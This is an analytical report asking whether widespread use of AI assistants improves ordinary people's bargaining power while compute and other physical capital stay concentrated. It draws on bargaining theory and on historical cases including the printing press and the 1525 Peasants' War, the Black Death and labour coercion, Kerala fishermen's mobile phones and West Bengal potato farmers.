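# Does mass access to AI assistants shift bargaining power if physical capital stays concentrated?

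## The question, and what bargaining power means

Bargaining power is the ability to obtain a larger share of a gain that two or more parties produce together. A nurse with three job offers has more of it than a nurse with one, and a landlord has more of it in a town with no other empty flats. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, roughly a billion people have started using AI assistants, general AI models that a person can ask for advice or authorise to act on their behalf. The chips and data centres that run these models, or "compute", belong mostly to a few companies. Power stations, land and commercial buildings also have far fewer owners than users, and governments control the courts, police and armies that enforce ownership. This report counts all of these as physical capital. The question is whether mass access to assistants, meaning a usable assistant at a price most people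 can pay, gets ordinary people better terms from those who hold the physical capital.

One common answer is yes. People who could never afford a lawyer, an accountant or an agent can now consult something close to one at any hour, so they are at less of a disadvantage when they negotiate a wage, bring a claim, organise their colleagues or start a firm. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, the December 2026 announcement of an assistant that works in the background, gives household examples. The assistant notices a jump in an internet bill and looks for a better deal, starts a refund request when a television drops in price soon after purchase, and watches the listings for an apartment within budget. These are a company's illustrations of its own product, not measured results, but they are plausible. An essay in GeekWire reports a larger claim by Daphne Koller, a computer scientist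 who co-founded the online course company Coursera, that AI makes once-scarce reasoning abundant, as dams and grids did with power.

The other common answer is that the gains from AI assistance go to whoever owns the things it cannot replace. A tenant with excellent legal advice still needs a flat, and other applicants have the same advice. *All Watched Over* (2026), an essay on the blog Windows on Theory by an author who works on AI safety, applies this worry to AI itself. It argues that personal computers spread power in the 1970s because machines became small and cheap, whereas AI models improve through more compute, data and electricity. The best models therefore keep getting bigger, and the few parties able to pay for them might capture all the value they generate. The essay treats this as a likely default that people and legislators can still change.

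The GeekWire essay fairly complains that the two camps in this dispute rarely address each other's arguments. Optimists argue about who gets to use AI, and pessimists argue about who controls it. Both can be right, just as anyone can plug into an electric grid while a few owners hold the turbines. But the comparison doesn't show how the gains are divided. How much a household benefits from the grid depends on what it can do with the electricity, whether it could buy from another supplier, and what else it must pay for before it can use the electricity.

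### Users, owners and spending

Access to AI assistants is already widespread. *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026) reports OpenAI's December figures for ChatGPT alone, which were about 1.2 billion weekly active users and more than 100 million paying subscribers. In February the weekly figure was a little over 900 million. Roughly one weekly user in twelve pays, but this overstates how many individuals pay because the subscriber total includes business subscriptions.

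The headline figure of 1.2 billion weekly users needs some discounting because it may count some people more than once. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) cites a footnote in a 2025 study by OpenAI researchers and academics, who counted logins and, for visitors without an account, browser cookies. Someone with two accounts, or someone who visits logged out from a phone and a laptop, can therefore appear twice. Nobody outside the company has a reliable estimate of how many people the figure represents, and it is unclear whether OpenAI still counts this way. If a third were duplicates, 800 million people would remain, before adding anyone who uses only a rival product. The count also doesn't measure the quality of access. A weekly user may have asked for one recipe, and the $20 a month for a leading model is much harder to afford for a farm labourer in a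 poor country than for an American office worker.

Ownership of AI compute is at least as concentrated as the question implies. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, less than any one of the largest American owners. The estimates are based on company disclosures and analysts' reports, exclude smuggled chips, and assign some jointly owned data centres to a single company. Ownership would still be highly concentrated if they were wrong by a few percentage points.

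However, the companies that sell AI assistants do not always own the compute they run on. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic, the makers of ChatGPT and Claude, do not own the vast majority of the compute they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. A subscriber's access to either assistant therefore depends on two bargains, one between the subscriber and the assistant's maker and another, in which the subscriber has no part, between the maker and the owners of the compute.

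Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute is used by AI developers that rent their chips. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, with a plausible range of 1.25 to 2.2 million, and Anthropic about 1.2 million. OpenAI split its compute that year roughly evenly between research and serving around a billion users, so each user's share of the serving compute was about a thousandth of a chip. That share can still be very useful, but it is a poor basis for calling the user an owner. OpenAI used perhaps 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute. Together with Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta, it probably used less than half.

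The owners are rapidly buying more. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, put five companies' combined spending plans for 2026 at as much as $828 billion, which approaches what the United States spends on defence in a year. Amazon expects to spend $220 billion, Google's parent Alphabet no more than $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion, Meta at most $145 billion, and SpaceX, which now includes Elon Musk's AI company xAI, at most $88 billion. For the first four, *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a commentator's running tally, gives $720 to $740 billion, with over $515 billion spent by the end of September.

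Not all of this money buys AI chips. Amazon's figure also covers robots and satellites, according to D'Innocenzio's (2026) Associated Press report, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*, though the company spent far less, $128 billion, in all of 2025. Four of the five companies in Quiroz-Gutierrez's total, all but Microsoft, also spent more cash in the third quarter of 2026 than their operations brought in. The sums are therefore better evidence that joining the owners is expensive than that the owners are already taking the gains from AI, since most of them are, for now, spending ahead of income they expect later.

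### The basic terms

Whether that income arrives, and at whose expense, depends on a few ideas from the economics of bargaining.

The *surplus* is what two parties gain by dealing with each other, beyond what each would have without a deal. A party's *outside option* is what it would have without the deal. For a worker, that is the next best job, self-employment, or unemployment benefit. For an employer, it is the next applicant or an empty post. *Replaceability* is how cheaply one party can find a substitute for the other. It is closely tied to outside options, because an employer who can replace a worker cheaply is nearly as well off if that worker leaves.

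*Complementary inputs* are worth more together than apart, so a cheap supply of one raises the value of the other. *Rent*, in economics, is income from owning something scarce, beyond what is needed to keep it in use. Suppose a loaf of bread sells for 5 in a village with only one oven. The flour costs 2 and the baker's time is worth 1, so the oven's owner can charge up to 2 a loaf. Running the oven costs 0.50 a loaf, so up to 1.50 of that charge is rent. Now the price of flour falls to 1. The oven can still bake only so many loaves, so the price of bread stays at 5, and the owner can raise the charge to 3, leaving the bakers no better off.

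This result depends on the village having only one oven. If it had ten, half of them idle, their owners would undercut one another until the fee fell towards 0.50, and the saving on flour would go to the bakers or, once the bakers competed too, to people who eat bread. Concentrated ownership is therefore not enough to produce rent. The scarce thing must also be hard to do without and hard to get from someone else. The five companies that own most of the world's AI compute are racing to build more, and they may end up with more than users need, which would push prices down. Users also have some protection from open-weight models, which anyone with suitable hardware can download and run. City-centre land differs from compute because its supply is not growing.

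### Dividing the surplus

In 1950, the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for how two parties would divide a surplus. He listed conditions that a reasonable settlement should meet, including that the parties divide the whole surplus and that parties in identical positions get identical results. He proved that only one settlement meets them all, the one that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains. When both sides simply care about money, that settlement is an equal split, so each side gets its outside option plus half the surplus. With a surplus of 40, for example, gains of 20 and 20 have a product of 400, while gains of 30 and 10 have a product of 300.

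Take a worker and an employer who produce 100 a day together. Her outside option is 40 and the employer's is 20. The surplus is 100 − 40 − 20 = 40, so she gets 40 + 20 = 60 and the employer gets 20 + 20 = 40. If *Y* is what they produce, *a* her outside option and *b* the employer's, then her pay is

*a* + (*Y* − *a* − *b*)/2 = (*Y* + *a* − *b*)/2.

An AI assistant can change any of the three quantities.

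| What the assistant changes | Output | Her outside option | Employer's outside option | Surplus | She gets | Employer gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 40 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| Output only | 120 | 40 | 20 | 60 | 70 | 50 |
| Her outside option only | 100 | 60 | 20 | 20 | 70 | 30 |
| Employer's outside option only | 100 | 40 | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 |
| All three | 120 | 60 | 60 | 0 | 60 | 60 |

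When the assistant only helps the worker do her job better, output rises to 120 and she and the employer each take half of the extra 20, which brings her pay to 70. When it only helps her find other work or work for herself, her outside option rises to 60 and she also gets 70, but the extra 10 comes from the employer. She gains bargaining power only in the second case, where her share of the total rises from 60% to 70%. In the first, her share falls to a little over 58%, even though she earns more.

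The fourth row shows the case that worries pessimists, in which the assistant is good enough that anyone who has it can do her job. Someone else whose outside option is 40 will take the job for 40, so the employer can get 60 without her. That leaves no surplus to divide, and she gets 40, the same as she would get by leaving.

All three changes together return her pay to 60, but the employer's income has risen from 40 to 60, so the employer has taken all of the extra output. Her labour share, the part of income that goes to people for their work, has fallen from 60% to 50%. At the start she earned 20 more than she could get elsewhere, and now she earns no more than that. Once she is fully replaceable, her pay depends on her outside option rather than her productivity. If the assistant improved further and output rose to 200 while her outside option stayed at 60, she would still earn 60, because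 the employer could hire a replacement for that amount and keep the other 140.

This gives a test for any case in which something expensive becomes cheap. The output effect is the change in what the two sides can produce together (*Y*). The outside-option effect is the change in what the weaker party could get without the deal (*a*), and the replaceability effect is the change in what the stronger party could get without the weaker one (*b*). Optimists about AI assistants mostly have in mind the output and outside-option effects, while pessimists mostly have in mind replaceability. Under Nash's rule, they disagree about whether *Y* + *a* rises by more than *b*, an empirical question whose answer may well differ for a tenant, a litigant and a programmer.

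Physical capital affects all three quantities, most plainly her outside option. Advice on how to open a workshop raises what she could earn alone only if she can also get premises, machines and a power supply, and whoever owns those will take part of the proceeds. If advice is cheap but premises are expensive, her outside option might rise from 40 to 45 rather than to 60. Enforcement also matters, because the rule assumes that nobody can simply seize the 100 and that the employer will actually pay the 60.

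Organising, which optimists often cite, can make workers harder to replace. Suppose that the assistant has made all three changes, and that the workers and everyone who might replace them agree to refuse the job below a common wage. If that returns the employer's outside option to 20, her pay is (120 + 60 − 20)/2 = 80. An assistant could help with the paperwork and messages, but it is less clear whether the agreement would hold if a stranger who needs the money were willing to accept less.

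### The equal split is an assumption

The two sides need not split the surplus equally. Nash got that result by assuming that neither party is the better bargainer, which is a sensible starting point for a theory but a doubtful description of a cleaner facing a hotel chain. Economists often replace the half with a weight between 0 and 1. If the worker's weight is 0.3, she gets her outside option plus 30% of the surplus. In the example, she then gets 52 at the start, 58 when only output rises, 66 when only her outside option rises, 40 when she only becomes replaceable, and 60 when all three change. The assistant, which left her where she was under an equal split, now leaves her 8 better off. With a weight of 0.7, the same three changes take her from 68 to 60. A worker who was already getting most of the surplus has the most to lose from becoming replaceable, while a worker who was getting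 little of it gains much more from a better outside option than from higher output.

An assistant might also change the weight, for example by coaching a nervous person through a pay negotiation. That helps only if there is a surplus to divide. In the last row of the table the surplus is zero, so the weight makes no difference.

The economist Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model explains where the weight comes from. Two sides take turns making offers, both lose from delay, and the more patient side gets more. Someone with a week's savings does worse than an employer who can wait a quarter, whatever either of them knows about negotiation. In versions of the model where a party may also walk away, an outside option matters only if it beats what the party would get by staying. Two equally patient parties would split the original 100 equally, so she would get 50 and her outside option of 40 would make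 no difference. An option of 60 would raise her pay to 60. An option of 45, which may be nearer to what cheap advice can do for someone without premises or savings, would leave her pay at 50.

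## The printing press and the German Peasants' War of 1525

Economic historians have studied the printing press more closely than most other cases in which information became cheaper. Johannes Gutenberg began printing with movable type in Mainz around 1450. Until then, scribes had copied nearly every European book by hand. Over the next fifty years the price of books fell by two-thirds, but the press did not make land, ships or weapons cheaper.

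Some of the new books gave the kind of practical help that people now get from an AI assistant. From the 1480s printers sold "commercial arithmetics", which taught readers to convert currencies, work out interest and divide profits, and merchants' manuals with tables that spared them the calculation. A few poor people used books to rise in society. Thomas Platter, born in 1499, wandered Europe penniless, began school at 18, made rope in Zurich to pay for his reading, taught himself Hebrew and Greek, and eventually became a wealthy schoolmaster, professor and printer. But the main buyers were merchants, lawyers, officials and prosperous artisans, who already had a business where they could use what they read.

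### Cities with and without a press

Dittmar (2011), in *Information Technology and Economic Change*, measured how the printing press affected city growth. By 1500 printers had set up in 205 European cities, about one in nine. Dittmar compared the population growth of these cities with that of similar cities without a press, allowing for differences in size, location, universities and political institutions. Deaths outnumbered births in cities then, so a city grew only if people moved there, and growth is a rough sign of how much it had to offer. The cities that had a press by 1500 grew no faster than the others between 1400 and 1500, but grew about 20 percentage points more between 1500 and 1600.

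Printers might have picked towns that were about to boom, so Dittmar used distance from Mainz to estimate the effect of the press. Casting metal type was a trade secret, known at first to a handful of men in Mainz, and their apprentices spread it outwards, so towns nearby tended to get a press sooner. Distance from Mainz was clearly related to town growth only after printing began. If the press explains that change, its effect on growth was about 78 percentage points over the century. Distances from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice and Wittenberg showed no such pattern, which supports the method. But the estimate is very imprecise, with a margin of error from almost nothing to about three times the baseline, so the 20-point figure is safer to use.

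It is much harder to tell who within those cities gained. Dittmar had no figures for income per head by city, and the wage records cover few cities, almost all of which had a press, so there are few cities without one to compare them with. Those records do show skilled wages rising relative to unskilled wages after presses arrived. Economists had looked for an effect on productivity or income per head across whole economies and found none. People presumably moved to printing cities because life there looked better than at home, but merchants could still have taken most of the gain, with newcomers earning only a little more than they had in their villages.

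The gain also depended on location. Ports with an early press grew far faster than ports without one, but in other cities the advantage was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The port comparison rests on only 45 cities, but a plausible explanation is that a merchant who can calculate exchange rates and keep proper books earns more from those skills if he can also ship goods cheaply by water. Bookkeeping and shipping were complementary inputs, and bookkeeping was the cheaper of the two.

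### The Twelve Articles

Most Germans in 1525 were peasants who had no use for a table of exchange rates, and the press reached them through religion and politics instead. After Martin Luther's criticisms of the Catholic Church began to circulate in 1517, printers produced pamphlets in German for a mass public, and people who could not read heard others read them aloud. Early in 1525, peasants in Upper Swabia, in the south-west, formed three "regiments". According to Deutschlandmuseum's *The German Peasants’ War*, their representatives met in the city of Memmingen to agree on demands to present to the Swabian League, an alliance of the region's rulers.

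Sebastian Lotzer, a journeyman furrier and lay preacher, condensed more than three hundred local complaints into *Grievances and Demands*, better known as the Twelve Articles. The peasants objected that lords "hold us as their own property" and asked for release from serfdom unless someone could show from the gospel that they were serfs. They wanted free firewood from woods that lords had taken without buying them, and the return of common meadows and fields acquired in the same way. They asked that labour dues be limited to what lord and peasant had agreed, with payment for any extra work. Where a holding could not support its rent, they wanted people of good standing to inspect it and set a fair one. They also called for an end to the death duty, which took property from widows and orphans. Lotzer closed by offering to withdraw any article that proved contrary to Scripture.

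Apart from the articles on pastors, tithes and the courts, nearly all of the demands concern physical capital and the right to leave. A family with firewood, fish and common grazing could hold out longer against a lord, and a free peasant could look for another lord. In the terms of the previous section, meeting these demands would have raised the peasants' outside option. Print could spread the demands but could not give peasants the resources they asked for.

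Printing spread the peasants' demands very fast. The Twelve Articles went through 25 printings within weeks, and Bader (2016), in a note for the Bavarian cultural portal bavarikon, puts the total at about 25,000 copies in two months. Rebels elsewhere modeled their own lists on the text. A village that had once haggled alone with its lord could now see that hundreds of others wanted the same things, which must have made it easier to hold together. Peasants had rebelled before printing, though, and the Hussites of Bohemia fought for more than a decade in the early fifteenth century without a press. Printing probably made the revolt of 1525 larger and more uniform, but nobody can say how much smaller it would otherwise have been.

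The lords held the land and most of the trained soldiers. Monasteries were the largest landowners in many German territories and often owned as much as a third of the farmland, according to *The Economic Consequences of Martin Luther* (2017), a column on Naked Capitalism. Carleton College's *12 Articles of the Upper Swabian Peasants* describes the peasants as an organised army with some experienced leaders and its own political structure. At Böblingen in May 1525 the rebels had 18 guns, but the Swabian League's cavalry surrounded them and killed about 3,000, though estimates run from 2,000 to 9,000. The League lost no more than about 40 men.

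The usual figure for the whole war is 100,000 dead, but it comes from estimates made at the time and is reliable only as an order of magnitude. Carleton College describes policy after the war as more oppressive than before it.

This outcome does not fit the simple bargaining model, in which the weaker party's worst case is that no deal is made. The lords had nobody else to bring in the harvest, and printing could not replace farm labour. If being hard to replace were enough, the peasants should have won some concessions. But the lords gave up less by killing some of the rebels and frightening the rest back to work than they would have by improving the peasants' terms.

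### Who got the monasteries

The Reformation broke up a large concentration of land. In Protestant territories, more than two-thirds of monasteries near towns had closed by 1600. *Religious Competition and Reallocation* (Cantoni, Dittmar and Yuchtman, 2017) traces where the property went and explains the outcome in terms of bargaining power.

Before 1517, they argue, the Catholic Church was the only source of religious approval in western Europe. Rulers wanted that approval because it made their subjects more willing to obey, and in return they gave the Church land, tax exemptions and a share of political power. Once Protestant preachers offered an alternative, a prince could threaten to turn to them instead. The preachers were in a weaker position, since without a friendly prince the emperor might suppress them. Many of them first wanted monastic wealth to fund pastors, schools and poor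 relief, with the prince receiving only what was left. The peasants had asked for something similar in their second article, which would have used the tithe on grain to support the pastor and then the poor. Over time the theologians conceded more, and some wrote the legal opinions that justified the seizures.

Cantoni and colleagues found clear signs that the ruler grew richer in 16 of 18 Protestant territories. In Hesse, 40% of monastic wealth went to the ruler. In Ruppin, north of Berlin, the ruler's share of the land rose from 21% to 39% over the sixteenth century. Count Enno II of East Frisia turned one monastery into a summer residence for himself and another into a home for his brother. Across Germany, new building shifted from churches to palaces and administrative offices, especially in Protestant areas. There was no matching rise in schools or hospitals.

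The count of 16 relies largely on one historian's descriptions of each territory, not on full accounts, and the Hesse figure leaves 60% for other uses. Some of the money in Saxony supported orphans and the poor. Ordinary believers also paid less for religion, because they had fewer clergy to support and no indulgences to buy. But the land passed from one set of large owners to another, the people who had just put down the revolt.

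### Cities that wrote schooling and poor relief into law

Townspeople did better than the peasants. Dittmar and Meisenzahl (2019), in *Public Goods Institutions, Human Capital, and Growth*, studied 239 German cities, 103 of which passed and kept laws known as church ordinances. Besides regulating worship, these laws set up public schools that were free for poor children and put hospitals and poor relief under the city government. They also moved church income into an audited "common chest" to keep officials from embezzling it.

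Citizens outside the ruling oligarchies forced these laws through, often against the council's wishes. In Wittenberg, popular pressure pushed the council to pass the first ordinance in 1522, in defiance of the local prince. In Augsburg, artisans rioted until the council gave up its religious neutrality. Among cities with presses, those that later passed the laws had already begun to print more religious works than the rest, which suggests that pamphlets helped.

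The laws seem to have had lasting effects. By 1800 the cities that had adopted them were 24% to 37% larger than comparable cities, and had 35% to 40% more residents prominent enough to appear in a national biographical dictionary. Cities that became Protestant without passing a law showed no advantage. However, a city with lively, educated citizens might both pass good laws and prosper. To test whether the laws themselves mattered, Dittmar and Meisenzahl looked at outbreaks of plague in the early 1500s. Plague struck some cities and spared their neighbours more or less by chance, and it weakened the local elite, who often fled. The cities it struck were more likely to adopt the laws, and they later grew more.

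These results measure population and prominent people, not wages, and the schools were meant mainly to train administrators and clergy. The few cities that were already large in 1500 showed no visible gains. Still, free schooling and audited poor relief benefited people with little property.

The citizens had read many of the same pamphlets as the peasants, but they faced different rulers. A riot could directly threaten a city council, which sat within the same walls as the people it governed, whereas a territorial lord could call on an army from outside. City constitutions also gave citizens ways to press their demands that villages under a lord did not have. Cheap print helped people who already had some power over their rulers much more than it helped people who had none.

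### The Black Death: scarce workers and no new tool

A century before Gutenberg, workers in much of Europe won better terms without any new way of getting information. The Black Death of 1346 to 1353 killed roughly a third to a half of the population. Land and buildings survived, so each remaining worker had more of both to work with, and landowners competed for labour. In England, which has some of the best wage records, the Crown passed laws to hold wages at their old level, but on most estimates real wages still roughly doubled by the mid-fifteenth century. Serfdom faded across western Europe as peasants moved to vacant farms or to towns.

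Eastern Europe also lost people, but over the following centuries serfdom there grew harsher. In 1970 the economist Evsey Domar argued that scarce labour makes free workers expensive, so landowners have more to gain from tying workers down to avoid paying the market wage. But this predicts more serfdom in the west too. Naked Capitalism's *Labour Scarcity and Labour Coercion* (2018) summarises the dispute that followed. One group of historians held that scarcity freed serfs by giving them somewhere else to go. Robert Brenner replied in 1976 that the same scarcity had accompanied opposite results in east and west, so it could not have caused either.

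Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, built a model in which labor scarcity can either increase or reduce coercion. The employer chooses how much to spend on "guns", their word for anything that makes refusal worse for the worker, including guards, courts that favor him and confiscated identity papers. At the same time he offers a contract, with a wage if the work succeeds and perhaps a punishment if it fails. A worker who refuses gets *ū* − *g*, where *ū* is what life elsewhere is worth to her and *g* is the harm the employer can do before she gets away. If life elsewhere is worth 40 and the guns take away 15, he can keep her with a contract worth 25 to her.

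Guns are most useful to an employer who wants a lot of effort. A worker who owns nothing has no savings to forfeit, so the employer motivates her mainly by promising a wage if the work succeeds. The harder she works, the more often he has to pay. Coercion lets him promise a lower wage, which saves him the most when he would have to pay often. He therefore buys more guns when her product sells for more, because he wants more effort, and fewer when her outside option improves, because she then works less hard for him.

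Labour scarcity has two opposing effects on coercion. Fewer workers produce less grain, so its price rises, which is Domar's effect. Workers also become more valuable elsewhere, which is the effect his critics stressed. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, coercion increases only if scarcity raises the price of output more than it raises the value of workers' outside options. Western peasants could leave for larger, freer towns. The East had fewer and smaller towns, so Acemoglu and Wolitzky think depopulation there probably raised grain prices more than it raised the value of leaving.

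Under Nash's rule, a worker who becomes more productive gets part of the extra output. In the coercion model, she can end up worse off because her employer has more reason to coerce her. Workers therefore also have a reason to avoid skills that are useful only to the person coercing them. This result doesn't predict what will happen to most users of AI assistants, since they can quit their jobs, but it does apply to the millions of people in forced labour today.

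Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model explains a contrast that historians already knew about, which a flexible enough model can usually do. *Contagious Coercion* (Raster 2023) tests the idea more directly in Estonia, where German-speaking lords ruled Estonian serfs. Raster collected thousands of documents recording how much labour each manor demanded, and compared manors that lost many people in the plagues of 1605–6, 1657 and 1710–12 with manors that lost few. The last plague killed an estimated 57% of the population. The death rate varied greatly from place to place and was unrelated to what the manors had been like beforehand, so the comparison is a good one. Where more serfs died, lords demanded more work from the survivors, and the effect was stronger where serfs had fewer alternatives. The lords also controlled access to the towns and returned runaways to one another. This shows that labour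 scarcity can make workers worse off when they have nowhere to go, though it doesn't prove what happened after the Black Death.

### From Gutenberg to Hearst

In 2026, AI is often compared to the printing press. In a GeekWire essay on access and control, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni writes that the press broke Rome's monopoly on scripture, and that four centuries later it built William Randolph Hearst's newspaper empire. The same technology first widened access and later concentrated power.

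The first half of the claim holds up, but the powerful benefited much sooner than four centuries later. Princes began seizing monasteries in the 1520s, within a decade of Luther's first protest, without owning the presses. They gained this land while readers were gaining access to scripture, partly through the same events.

The second half depends on a change in the cost of printing. Around 1500 a full set of equipment cost a craftsman four to ten years' wages. Most printers needed a backer, but guilds and governments put few obstacles in their way. With so many competitors, merely owning a press cannot have brought much rent. Hearst's newspapers, by contrast, ran on huge steam and electric presses, telegraph services and national advertising, which few could afford. By this measure the companies building the leading AI models look more like Hearst than like a printer in Strasbourg. Open-weight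 models are closer to the early press, for those who can afford the hardware to run them.

The comparison fails in two other ways. Readers kept the books they bought, whereas most people rent their AI assistant from a company that can change the price or withdraw the service. A book could also teach a clerk arithmetic but could not do the clerk's job, and print did not make the peasants and artisans of the 1520s easier to replace.

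Optimists can fairly answer that 1525 is too early to judge. Cheap texts made mass literacy possible, and cities began to open schools where teachers used printed grammars with children who would never learn Latin. Over several generations, reading let people check contracts, follow lawsuits, learn trades from manuals and organise by letter. The trade unions and mass parties of the nineteenth century are hard to imagine without it. On this view, the early winners took the land, but readers' descendants gained something larger, mostly after 1600.

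I think a version of this is right — 

the gains were large and in the end reached ordinary people, but the press alone doesn't explain them. Literacy also needed schools, and in the German cities citizens won those by political pressure. Dittmar's own estimates of the press's share of European city growth in the sixteenth century run from 18% to 68%, too wide a range to settle much. Print also had costs. It helped to spread the religious divisions behind the Thirty Years War of 1618 to 1648, in which parts of north-eastern Germany lost as much as 30% of their people and the output of German presses fell by about 80%.

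Literacy and serfdom long coexisted in Estonia. The Reformation brought the first publications in Estonian and a slow growth of schools, yet the lords kept demanding more labour. They abolished serfdom only in 1816 and 1819, after revolts and under the influence of Enlightenment ideas that had come partly through educated pastors. Estonians could now legally move and own land, but the lords still held the land, few peasants had money to buy any, and many faced eviction. Labour dues remained legal until the middle of the century, and by most accounts the former serfs were poorer in the first decades after abolition than before it.

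## Mobile phones and the internet for fishermen, farmers and office workers

After 1816 Estonian peasants could leave their lords, but few had anywhere better to go. In the 1990s, sardine fishermen in northern Kerala, on India's south-west coast, had several beach markets within reach but couldn't tell from sea which were short of fish. The markets opened from five to eight in the morning, storing the catch overnight cost too much, and a boat had time to visit only one. So nearly every crew sailed home and took whatever price it found there.

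*The Digital Provide* (Jensen, 2007) describes one such morning. On 14 January 1997, 11 boats reached the beach at Badagara, found no buyers left and dumped their sardines in the sea. At Chombala and Quilandi, both within 15 kilometres, sardines cost nearly 10 rupees a kilo, and 27 buyers were about to go home without any. An average boat at Badagara lost as much as 3,400 rupees, then about $95, by landing there instead of at one of the other two beaches.

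### Phones on the Kerala coast

Mobile phone coverage reached this coast in three stages, in January 1997, July 1998 and May 2000. The towers were close enough to shore that boats could get a signal 20 to 25 kilometres out. Jensen surveyed 300 fishing crews at 15 markets every Tuesday from September 1996 to May 2001, so he could compare stretches of coast that had just gained coverage with stretches that did not have it yet.

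Before mobile phones arrived, every crew in the survey sold its catch at or near its home beach. Once a region had coverage, 60% to 75% of its boats acquired a phone, and on a typical day about a third of crews sold elsewhere. The gap between the highest and lowest price among the five markets in a region fell from more than 7 rupees a kilo to under 2 in the first two regions and to 2.6 in the third. The share of boats that failed to sell their catch fell from 5–8% to zero. Regions without coverage saw little change until they got it. A boom in demand or a change in fishing policy is very unlikely to have caused the same changes on three separate dates, each time only where phones had just arrived.

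Fishermen's profits rose by about 8%, or 133 rupees a day, because they sold an extra 23 kilos of fish a day that they would once have thrown away. The price they received for the fish they sold fell by 0.44 rupees a kilo, about 5%. The retail price of sardines fell by almost as much, 0.39 rupees a kilo or about 4%, so the traders in between seem to have kept roughly the same margin. The two price figures come from separate surveys, and the retail one is imprecise.

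In the bargaining formula, the phones mainly raised output. They also improved each fisherman's outside option, and the buyers' too, since a wholesaler in Chombala could now call a boat off Badagara. There were many small traders on both sides and, as far as Jensen could learn, no price-fixing, so neither side could keep the whole gain.

The owners of the largest boats bought phones first. A handset cost about 5,000 rupees and paid for itself in less than two months. Crews with phones gained 184 rupees a day, and crews without them still gained 97 because boats with phones took their surplus elsewhere instead of flooding the local beach.

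### What the fishermen already had

For *On the Importance of Price Information to Fishers and to Economists*, Srinivasan and Burrell (2015) spent three months in Kerala in 2012 and conducted 80 interviews, many of them at Chaliyam, one of Jensen's 15 markets. They accept that phones evened out prices, but they doubt that phones would do the same anywhere else.

Their main reason is credit. In earlier decades, financiers lent boat owners money and then bought the catch at a price they set themselves. A fisherman in debt had to sell to his lender even if he knew the prices elsewhere on the coast. From the 1980s, fishermen's unions and cooperatives pressed for change. The cooperatives lent money for boats and hired auctioneers who worked for the fishermen, and the state set up cooperatives of its own. Migrants returning from the Middle East also invested their savings in boats. By the time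 phones arrived, many owners could land their catch where they liked.

Even so, mostly the large boats used this freedom. A ring-seine unit, which surrounds a shoal with a huge net, had a crew of 45 to 50 and cost 6 to 7.5 million rupees, over $100,000. Its owners deliberately borrowed from investors at several landing places so that someone they knew would auction the fish wherever they landed. A gillnet boat, with four or five crew, cost perhaps a seventh as much and usually had one investor, at its home landing place. One gillnet owner had sold elsewhere only five or six times in the past year, and only because he had been fishing near those places. Crews like his valued their phones for calling ahead to the auctioneer, sharing good fishing spots and summoning help at sea, but rarely used them to choose a market.

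Srinivasan and Burrell also found some lenders who required fishermen to sell to them, and buyers who colluded to lower prices. Jensen's interviewees had reported neither. The industry may have changed in the eleven years between the two studies, and 80 interviews cannot show how much of the 8% gain depended on the cooperatives. A reasonable guess is that the gain would have been smaller on a coast where the old financiers still set the price.

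### Potato farmers who knew the price

*Asymmetric Information and Middleman Margins* (Mitra, Mookherjee and colleagues, 2018) comes close to testing the effect of information alone, in 72 potato-growing villages in West Bengal, in eastern India. Farmers there sold more than 90% of their marketed crop to traders from their own village, who resold it at wholesale markets about 8 kilometres away. Farmers received 44% to 46% of the wholesale price, and the traders kept between half and 71% of the difference after paying their costs. When the price in the cities rose by 1 rupee, the wholesale price rose by about 0.81 rupees and the farmers' price by 0.02.

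From January to November 2008, the researchers gave some farmers the previous day's wholesale price. In 24 villages, callers phoned four farmers every morning. In another 24, a local shopkeeper posted the price in three public places, and the remaining 24 received no price information. The team supplied the phones and blocked outgoing calls so that farmers could not use them to look for buyers. The information made farmers' estimates of market prices about 14% more accurate.

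On average, the farmers received no more for their potatoes and sold no more of them, but the scheme's effect on the price they got depended on the wholesale price. When the wholesale price was near the bottom of its range, farmers who had not received calls themselves, but lived in a village where others had, were paid about 9% less per kilo than they would have been without the scheme. When it was near the top, they were paid about 12% more.

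Mitra and colleagues explain this with a bargaining model. A farmer who refuses the village trader's offer can't sell at the wholesale market, but he can cart his potatoes to a small local market, typically 5 kilometres away, and sell to a different trader. Suppose that trader pays 2 rupees a kilo when the wholesale price is low and 3 when it is high, and each happens half the time. If the cart costs 0.25 a kilo, the farmer makes 1.75 a kilo from the trip when the wholesale price is low and 2.75 when it is high. A farmer who doesn't know the wholesale price expects to make 2.25, so the village trader offers him 2.25 every day and he accepts. If the trader offered less on low-price days, the farmer would suspect a trick and go to the local market.

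Now someone tells the farmer the wholesale price every morning. The village trader offers 1.75 rupees on bad days and 2.75 on good ones, so the farmer still averages 2.25. He now knows what his alternative is worth each day, but that alternative is no better than before. Suppose instead that he could sell directly to wholesale buyers, at 4 rupees on a bad day and 6 on a good one, paying 0.50 for cartage. The village trader would then have to offer 3.50 and 5.50.

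In practice the farmers sold less than 2% of their potatoes at the wholesale markets. Wholesale buyers told the researchers that small deals with farmers they didn't know were "not worth their while". Becoming a trader took years of apprenticeship, contacts with buyers in distant markets and about 50,000 rupees of capital, when a typical loan for planting potatoes was 8,000. The state government rarely licensed large firms to buy from farmers directly. More than 40% of the traders admitted that they told one another what they had recently offered.

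The traders' large margins do not appear to have been payment for insuring farmers against bad days. Traders who paid a steady price should have lost money when wholesale prices collapsed, but Mitra and colleagues found no sign of such losses, even though 2008 was a year of unusually low prices. The experiment covers one crop in one year, but an AI assistant that read out the wholesale price each morning would do the same job as the researchers' callers, and it would not by itself find the farmer another buyer.

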